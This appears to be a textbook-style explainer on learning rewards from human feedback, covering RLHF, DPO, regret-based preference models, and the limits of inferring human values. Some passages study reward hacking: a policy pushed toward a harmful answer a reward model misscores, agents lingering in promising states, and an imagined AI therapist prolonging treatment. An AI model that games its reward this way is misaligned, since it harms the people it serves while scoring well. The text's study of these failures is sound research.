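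In reward learning, the reward scores what the judge wants the machine to do, whereas in IRL it describes what a person gets out of their own actions. The coffee drinker loses 1 by leaving home because they dislike the walk, but they may be happy to send a robot out in the rain. The score also covers only what the judge can see. If a clip shows the robot coming home with a cup of coffee, the judge will probably approve, whether the robot bought the coffee or took it from another customer's table.

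### From comparisons to a trained model

Most reward models learn from comparisons and use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. With β set to 1, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable, which means minimising

loss = −average of log P(the preferred option beats the other)

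Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time. A's fitted reward is then higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.1. If judges also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A's reward must be about 2.2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C 90% of the time. Adding the same number to every reward changes none of these predictions.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers usually apply this to language models. They first fine-tune a model on good examples of the task. The model then writes pairs of answers to various prompts, people pick the better answer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to maximise

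expected reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also discourages the model from giving one high-scoring answer every time. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

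### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as a choice. To interpret it, a learner needs the set of options the person had and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The learner then applies the Boltzmann rule to the rewards of those behaviours.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | That trajectory |
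| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Written reward function | Every reward function they might have written | The behaviour it produces in the training environment |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the person expected it to do |

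A demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than a comparison does, because the person preferred it to every alternative, not just one. A comparison shows only how the judge values the differences between its two trajectories. If one route to a goal crosses a rug and the other goes round it, the judge's choice shows whether they mind the robot walking on the rug but not whether they want it to reach the goal.

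A comparison gives the learner the options the person chose between, but the learner has to infer the options behind a demonstration or a correction. For example, if a person cannot push a robot's arm above shoulder height but the learner assumes they can, it will interpret every low push as evidence that they want the arm low.

In the fourth row, even a handwritten reward function is only evidence of what its author wanted. The last row is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished robots according to how well the robots did relative to expectations. A learner that treated each +1 or −1 as the amount of reward the behaviour deserved would misinterpret this feedback. Comparisons raise a similar problem, because a person comparing two clips may not be adding up the rewards within each.

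### Partial return and regret

For example, a robot might be five steps from its goal, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. One clip shows it stepping towards the goal and another shows it stepping away.

| Clip | Partial return | Value of the state before | Value of the state after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | −1 | −5 | −4 | −5 − (−1 − 4) = 0 |
| Step away from the goal | −1 | −5 | −6 | −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2 |

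The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model predicts that judges will split 50/50. The regrets differ by 2, so the regret model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, will prefer the step towards the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) gives a more dramatic example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet.

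The researchers tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and an ordinary move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Since the researchers had taught the participants the reward function, the only parameter left to fit in each model was a scale factor.

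| Model | Loss on held-out preferences | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the losses into geometric averages. The regret model predicted people's preferences better than the partial-return model, but neither predicted them very well. When the researchers looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. Both models led to near-optimal driving when they had plenty of preferences to learn from, and the regret model did so more often when data were scarce. The comparison favoured partial return because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to worse driving than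 random moves.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, because the clips with zero regret rank highest and contain exactly the optimal actions. Comparisons based on partial return don't guarantee this. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble is equally likely to give −10 or a prize. An error-free judge ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. If the true prize is 11, a reward function that sets it at 9 fits the judge's choices perfectly, yet the safe action is wrongly optimal under it.

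Another failure occurs when tasks can vary in length. If every step towards a goal has a reward of −1, changing all the rewards to +1 does not affect how clips of equal length compare. But an agent trained on the changed rewards will avoid the goal, because reaching it would stop the rewards.

A judge who scores by regret would give the same answers under the coffee drinker's own reward function and under the shaped one that made setting off delightful and arriving horrible, because potential shaping changes rewards but not advantages. Those answers would identify the best way to the café while the street was open, but not what to do if it closed. If the judge scored by partial return instead, comparing a clip of someone setting off on foot with one of someone driving would be enough to tell the two reward functions apart.

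The regret model also assumes that the judge knows which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that allows for mistaken judges. It is called the bootstrapped return, and it adds the judge's own estimate of the value of the clip's last state to the partial return:

score = sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state)

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. A learner that knows the true map and assumes the preference reflects regret will conclude that the left edge is rewarding. A learner that fits r and V separately can instead attribute the preference to the person's estimate of V.

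Marklund and Van Roy prove that, if the judge ranks clips by how they expect events to continue, any r that fits all of the judge's preferences under that assumption also ranks long-run outcomes correctly. This result requires comparisons between clips that start in different states. If both clips in every pair start in the same state, a potential can move between r and V without changing any comparison, so r is ambiguous in the same way as in IRL.

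Researchers can try to make people's judgements fit a chosen preference model, rather than look for the model that fits people best. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three experiments that tried this. People followed the chosen model closely when they were shown each clip's partial return or regret, but this isn't practical because calculating those scores requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. People also followed the model closely when they were trained to judge by one of the two scores. In a follow-up that trained people on one task and tested them on another, the training had no effect for one of the models, perhaps because it tired people out. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

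### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers still assume partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if their judges actually score by regret. The loss has the same form whether it contains rewards or advantages, so the fitted "reward" approximates the optimal advantage. For the original walk to the café, it would be 0 for leaving home, −0.8 for staying in, 0 for entering the café and −3.8 for turning back.

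An agent does very well when its rewards are optimal advantages, which measure how far each action falls short of the best one. Its highest possible total is 0, which it gets only by never taking an inferior action. It learns faster than it would from the true rewards because it can find the best action without looking ahead. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves that the optimal policies stay the same whenever the best action in every state scores 0.

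Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot guarantee this, because they do not fix the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose every fitted reward is 1 too high. Leaving home and entering the café now score 1 each, and each step spent at home scores 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the café is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but staying in for ever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the robot never leaves home.

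Without discounting, an agent that can collect a positive total by going round a loop will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish once further steps would no longer raise its total. The researchers checked this prediction in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that maximised the fitted function as a reward with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction of which would do better was correct in 73 of them.

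If judges do score by regret, the simplest remedy is to take the highest-scoring action, because adding a constant to every score does not change which is highest. Another remedy is to let some clips run on after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. This moves the best score in each state towards 0, though not all the way. The constant is also harmless in tasks of fixed length, because it is added the same number of times for every policy.

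The consequences can be much worse if the reward model scores only states, not actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that such a model learns the value of each state plus a constant when judges score by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state. The model then rewards the agent for being in a promising position.

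Their example has three states, which we can imagine as a robot's trips for coffee. At home, the robot has a 1% chance per step of finding a place in the café's queue. Each step in the queue gives a reward of -1. The robot can stay in the queue or go to the counter, where it gets a reward of 100 for the coffee and then returns home. If it always goes for coffee when it can, its average reward is 0.97 per step.

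| State | True reward | Value, relative to home |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 |
| Queue | −1 | 97 |
| Coffee | 100 | 99 |

A robot that takes the last column as its reward earns 97 per step by standing in the queue and only about 1.9 per step by fetching coffee. It therefore stands in the queue forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Even slight confusion can cause this. If the reward model is right about home and coffee but gives the queue 5 instead of −1, standing there earns 5 per step and fetching coffee about 1. A model that had learned the advantage would avoid this, because staying in the queue has an advantage of about −2.

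The problem arises when a high-reward state is hard to revisit and the agent can easily linger in a state that leads to it. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier experiments on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward model, fitted to judgements of professional transcripts, assigns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Since a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the therapist may get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by moving on to longer ones.

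### Language models without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the assumption about judges. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model that maximises this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) ÷ Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

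r(x, y) = λ × log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two answers. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the probabilities the two language models give to the answers. Training on that loss makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues.

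Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and judges prefer A 75% of the time. The difference in reward is log 3. With λ = 1, the trained model gives A three times as often as B, which matches the judges' preferences. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as often. The Bradley–Terry model treats the 25% of judgements that favour B as noise around a single score, even if they come from people who consistently want something else. The same is true of RLHF, because both methods have the same optimum.

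The equation for r is IRL applied to a language model. It takes the model's probabilities and returns the reward that would explain them, as Cao and colleagues' formula does for a person walking to a café. It leaves one free number for each prompt, where their formula leaves one for each state. Researchers can also apply IRL to the human-written examples from the fine-tuning stage by treating each text as a demonstration chosen from all possible texts. The resulting reward would describe what the writers were trying to produce, whereas a reward fitted to comparisons describes what readers approve of.

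When a judge compares two complete answers to one prompt, partial return and regret make the same predictions, because the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. Their predictions differ in longer conversations, where a clarifying question may be of little use in itself but lead to a much better answer two turns later. Developers have typically trained chatbots to maximise the fitted score of each reply separately, ignoring later turns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that this makes little sense if the score is a reward but is right if it is an advantage, which already reflects what should follow.

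Contrastive preference learning makes the regret assumption explicit. In the soft model of the previous section, the advantage of an action is the logarithm of its probability, divided by β. A learner can therefore fit a policy directly to comparisons by making the actions in preferred clips more probable. Lin and Brown (2026) use the method in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* to learn safe behaviour from users with different goals, partly because a single reward model can reflect the preferences of whichever group supplied the most comparisons.

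In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to individual reasoning steps. DPO scores a step by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model is. Their method, RePO, also penalises a step if the text that follows it strays from what the trained model would have written. A sensible first step that leads to a muddled proof therefore gets a lower score than the same step followed by a good proof.

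On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a win rate of 60.1% after training with RePO and 44.5% after DPO. KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, reached 63.9%. Kim and colleagues also added pairs in which a complete, correct solution to a maths problem was preferred to the same solution with its ending cut off. With 30,000 such pairs, the accuracy of a smaller Qwen3 model trained with DPO rose from 72.6% to 77.7% on a set of school maths problems. The RePO version stayed at about 80%, which suggests that it already treated unfinished reasoning as worse.

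Kim and colleagues motivate the method with psychological research on how people imagine alternatives, but they did not train it on human judgements. Their general preference data were synthetic, and the preferred answer in the maths data was the correct one. The results are good evidence that RePO is a better training objective than DPO in these settings, but they provide little evidence about whether people judge text by regret. KTO's success shows that a method can do equally well without that assumption.

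### Optimising a fixed score

A reward model can fit its training data well and still produce a bad policy. The reward function with a prize of 9 had the lowest possible loss but ranked the wrong action highest. In the queue example, the reward that best fits unlimited data leads to the worst policy available. These failures come from information missing from the judges' choices or from a wrong model of the judges. A reward model that is right about almost everything can also fail, because optimisation can steer the policy towards the one case it gets wrong.

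Suppose a language model has 1,000 possible answers to a prompt, all equally likely at first. A hundred are good and worth 1 to the principal, 899 are useless and worth 0, and one is harmful and worth −10. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the harmful answer a 2, perhaps because the judges could not see the harm. Its average error is only 12/1,000, or 0.012. The formula for the optimal model then gives these results:

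| Price of moving, λ | Chance of a good answer | Chance of the harmful answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3.2% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | −9.95 |

The true reward nearly doubles after a little optimisation, but much more optimisation produces the harmful answer almost every time, while the score the developers can see rises throughout.

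*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves something similar in a much more general setting. It considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for the designer's true reward. If the agent's expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold v, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × KL(v ‖ q)

p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about a given outcome, averaged over the possible environments, for the outcome where that average is highest. q is slightly above the true reward that an agent could expect from maximising an uninformative proxy. KL(v ‖ q) measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability v differs from one that lands heads with probability q.

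If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the coins differ by about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and so at least 2.3 million comparisons, since each supplies at most one bit. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. The paper's estimate is far larger for an AI that maintains a company's software. It assumes that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of them in case most proved unattainable.

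The theorem also assumes that the agent can infer nothing about the reward of one outcome from the reward of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, and developers use reward models because they generalise from one case to similar ones. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argues that grouping may not help much because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But it still treats the groups as unrelated, so the bound could greatly overstate how much information a real reward model needs.

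A further theorem shows that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy improves on the best behaviour available without any information, as long as a strong enough penalty keeps the agent close to that behaviour. The theorem does not give the strength required, and choosing λ in the table above would require the last column, which depends on the true reward. The penalty also limits how much good the agent can do, though the paper suggests that an agent might avoid some of this loss by continuing to learn people's preferences while it acts.

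## Separating what people want from how they choose

Suppose someone chooses cake over salad 70% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the gap in utility is the log odds, log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in favour of cake. But suppose the cake is by the till, and its smell adds 1.5 to its score at the moment of choice without making the person any happier to have eaten it. The gap in utility is then 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so the person would be better off with the salad. Observing more of these choices would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but it wouldn't show how much the smell adds to the cake's score.

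| How the person chooses | Utility of cake minus utility of salad | Chance of taking cake | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule, β = 1 | 0.85 | 70% | Cake |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 5 | 0.17 | 70% | Cake |
| β = 1, with a temptation of 1.5 | −0.65 | 70% | Salad |
| β = −1, so the worse option is likelier | −0.85 | 70% | Salad |
| Takes cake 70% of the time whatever it is worth | Any number | 70% | Unknown |

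The data record only people's choices. To infer what people want, an observer has to assume a model of how they choose.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a general argument. Their first premise is that behaviour comes from a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

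The second premise is that the observer does not know the planner. Any reward function then fits, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Three pairs are especially easy to build:

- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the negative of that reward function
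- a planner that ignores rewards, and a reward of zero everywhere

Negating both the planner p and the reward R in any pair also leaves the policy unchanged. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the observed policy. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and always chooses the best action for that goal behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and always chooses the worst action for that goal.

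Potential shaping also left many rewards that fit, but a second environment could rule some out because the observer knew how the person chose. Here the policy already covers every situation and the mirror image fits in all of them, so a second environment cannot rule it out. A helper that guesses wrong can do badly. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest shortfall possible.

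Rejecting the first premise, that people have a reward function in their heads, would not help the observer much. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner-reward pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about which choices are mistakes, and a machine meant to help people needs those judgements whether or not a reward exists in the brain. The second premise is easier to attack. Everyone knows enough about people to think ordinary competence more likely than perfect incompetence, and the theorem's proof, which they call trivial, relies on planners that nobody would take seriously. The natural reply is to discount such planners by preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do with odd theories.

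### Whether simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines of code apply its planner to its reward to produce the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs. Each odd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The mirror image of a reasonable pair is also about as complex as the original, since it needs only two minus signs.

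They then conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer, because it has to specify how strong every bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A pair that settles such questions contains information about whose judgement it follows, and that information is not in the behaviour.

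This conjecture is the least secure step. A complete human policy is very complicated, and the shortest program for it may well represent something like aims and biases. In that case the reasonable pair would be about as short as the odd ones, but no shorter, and its mirror image would be about as short too.

A subtler problem is that pairs described as "about as short" can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. Two minus signs might add that many bits, and the prior would then favour health over illness after all. But the difference depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. It would be strange for a language's syntax to determine whether we infer that someone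 wants to be well.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting a program's running time does not rule out the pair with zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out all three odd pairs, but a combination that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the third in the rest can still meet this requirement.

### What people know about one another

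People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and suggest building a small set of these "normative assumptions" into machines.

Assuming that people's advance choices show what they really want would settle the lunch example. Suppose the person sometimes orders a day ahead, when they can't smell the cake, and then chooses it only 34% of the time. The log odds of choosing cake are −0.65 in advance and 0.85 at the till, so under this assumption the temptation is the difference, 1.5. But the behaviour doesn't establish the assumption, because an observer who thought that people know what they want only when the food is in front of them would call the advance order the mistake.

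Researchers can also estimate a choice model in a setting where they know the reward, such as Knox and colleagues' delivery game. To apply that model to lunch choices, they have to assume that the players adopted the reward they were taught and that people choose food the same way they compare clips of a van. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. According to Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, this approach had very little advantage over the Boltzmann rule, a result Shah and colleagues attributed to the brittleness of their neural network.

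An observer who asks people what they want still needs a model of how they report their wants, because answering is also behaviour. Someone who claims to prefer salad may be trying to make a good impression. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Statements are still useful because their errors differ from those in lunch choices. For example, the smell of cake can affect what someone picks for lunch, but it presumably has little effect on a questionnaire filled in at home.

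A more ambitious option is to examine the person's internal reasoning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the odds. Or she might want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but Alice acts sensibly under both, so opposite rewards do not always require an absurd planner. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Even then, the reader would have to trust that a variable called "cards" stands for the cards, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

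### Mistaken beliefs and inconsistent choices

Alice's two motives are hard to tell apart because each could explain her behavior when paired with a different belief. The same problem arose with Miriam, who might get a flu vaccine because she wrongly believes it works or because she likes injections. An observer can distinguish the two motives by telling her the vaccine doesn't work. If she was trying to avoid flu, she should then get vaccinated less often, and if she likes injections, the news should make no difference. The test assumes she believes what she hears.

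An observer may be unable to work out an agent's beliefs even when the agent chooses perfectly and the observer knows what it is trying to maximise. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work in its current patients. Doctors then want to use it on patients whose blood pressure is set by another drug. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen, but the better treatment for the new patients depends on which model is used. On a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1, the AI could believe the second treatment is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision, and neither decision in this example meets it.

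People's choices can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose cake gives a reward of 4 immediately and salad gives 6 a day later, and the person divides each reward by one plus the delay in days, a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the till, cake is worth 4 and salad 6/2 = 3, so they take the cake. A week ahead, cake is worth 4/8 = 0.5 and salad 6/9 = 0.67, so they order the salad. A constant discount factor could not produce this reversal, because an extra week would shrink both values by the same proportion. An observer who ignored the timing and saw the person choose each equally often would conclude that they value cake and salad equally.

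In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built models that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, infer a person's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This approach avoids the impossibility result by considering only a few planners, but choosing which planners to consider is itself a normative assumption.

### When the choice model is wrong

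Any short list of planners will leave out something about how real people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors matter. They consider a learner that has unlimited data but assumes a different choice model from the one the person follows. The assumed model is robust to this error if the learner still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. A weak standard of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and a strong one requires them to rank all policies the same way.

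| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any under which every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

In the lunch example, mistaking a β of 5 for a β of 1 changes the gap from 0.17 to 0.85 but leaves cake ahead. A temptation of 0.5 would also be harmless by the weak standard, because cake would still be 0.35 better and the person would choose the better option more often. A temptation of 1.5 makes the person more likely to choose the worse option, so the learner ranks the two in the wrong order. The tolerance for a wrong β applies only when β has the same value everywhere. If someone chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home,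 the learner can still find the best policies but may misrank the others.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. For example, the impatient neighbour walks to the café half the time and drives the other half. A learner is given rewards of 0 for walking and 0.5 for driving, and must infer the reward for entering the café on foot. The neighbour's discount factor is 0.5, so the correct reward is 0.5/0.5 = 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and so underestimates how much the neighbour values the café because it underestimates the neighbour's impatience.

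Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem requires exactly the same best policies, and they expect that a nearly correct discount factor would usually give nearly correct policies.

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a wrong model of human choice harms reward inference. A test on real people would have required knowing their true rewards, which is what reward learning tries to find out. The simulated people had biases including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and overconfidence about controlling chance. Each acted in 20 small random worlds, and a learner tried to identify the person's reward function from 64 candidates. When the learner wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a person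 who plans only four steps ahead in a grid goes for a small nearby prize because the large one is too far away for them to consider. The learner infers that the small prize is worth nearly as much as the large one.

With the correct model, by contrast, the learner could often infer more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. Given enough data, it did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on loss aversion. Chan and colleagues then tested a simulated driver who wants to merge into another lane and cares about speed to one of four degrees. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever the degree, so the learner typically gives the true degree a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who plans three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough,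 which raises that probability to 50%.

An observer can learn little about a person's reward from rational behaviour when many different rewards lead to the same action. A bias helps if it makes people with different rewards act differently, as randomness does under the Boltzmann rule. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly. That seems premature while nobody has a precise model of how real people plan. Their results give some reason for optimism, though, because in many cases a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann rule.

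### People who are still learning what they like

All these people know their own reward, even if they pursue it badly. But someone who has just moved to a new town doesn't know which café they will like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls this set-up probably the simplest assistance game in which the human is learning about their rewards.

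Suppose there are four cafés, each with a fixed chance of making a good coffee. Every morning a person asks a robot for a coffee from one of them. The robot fetches a coffee from that café or another, and the person drinks it. The robot sees the requests but never learns how the coffee tasted. Regret is the total reward lost by not always using the best café.

If the person already knew the best café and asked for it most often, the robot could fetch from whichever café they had requested most, and the expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long this went on. The same strategy can fail when the person is still learning. They might have one bad coffee at an excellent new café and go back to asking for a familiar one. The robot then keeps fetching from the familiar café, and neither of them learns that the new one is better.

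Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can succeed if the person asks most often for the café with the best average so far. The robot sometimes fetches from each café regardless of the request, less and less often but without ever stopping. On other mornings it fetches from the café requested most. The average regret per morning then approaches zero, even if the person would never have explored unaided.

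To succeed, a team also needs requests that carry enough information about which café is best. With N cafés and a probability f of choosing the wrong one, the requests must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits. For 1,024 cafés and a 10% chance of error, the minimum is 8 bits.

This is why someone who learns well alone may be hard to help. Conversely, a person who asks for the same café after a good coffee and a random different one after a bad coffee does poorly alone, because they leave the best café whenever it serves a bad coffee. But a robot can infer from each request whether the last coffee was good, so it can use the best known learning strategy on their behalf. Chan and colleagues trained robots to help several kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds, each with four options and a reward of 0 or 1.

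| How the person learns | Change in total reward, robot has the right model | Change, robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Takes the best so far 90% of the time, otherwise a random option | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Takes each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
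| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the person who switches after every loss had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. The slightly worse result in the last row comes from imperfect training, since a robot that simply obeyed would have left the regret unchanged. Across a dozen strategies, regret with help tended to be lower when the first five choices carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

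In a variant where the robot could either act or let the person choose, it learned to try the options on the person's behalf, then watch what they chose, then keep choosing the option they seemed to prefer. A robot trained with someone who already knew the best option did not try the options first. The simulated people are much simpler than real ones, and the robot needs to know how they learn. The mostly greedy person in the third row gained only from a robot trained for exactly that strategy.

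*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer without intervening. It considers two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming that its latest choice in each situation is the best one, but may learn nothing more. For example, someone who goes to the same café every day from the start has no regret whether that café is the only good one or all the cafés are equally good, so an observer can't tell which is true, however long they watch.

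The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using current estimates of the rewards that converge on the true values. Such a person keeps visiting the worse cafés, and how often they do so shows how much worse those cafés are. If someone with a β of 1 ends up dividing their visits among three cafés 60%, 30% and 10%, taking logarithms of these shares and shifting them to sum to zero gives rewards of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Early visits reflect mistaken estimates, but their share of the record shrinks, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error tends to zero as long as no option becomes vanishingly rare.

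The proof assumes that the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards, and that the person's tastes stay fixed while they learn. It is still only a conjecture that observers can also match the learner's eventual choice probabilities at a comparable rate. When actions have later consequences, the method recovers action values instead of rewards, so it would not settle whether Miriam dislikes flu or enjoys injections.

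## Assistance games, where only the human knows the reward

A robot that has inferred what someone wants still has to decide how to act on it. A robot that watches the coffee drinker every morning could use IRL to learn that coffee has a high reward. If it adopted that reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, and might drink the cup it was supposed to deliver.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) fixes this defect by giving the robot one permanent goal, to maximise the person's reward. When the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it then has a reason to bring them some.

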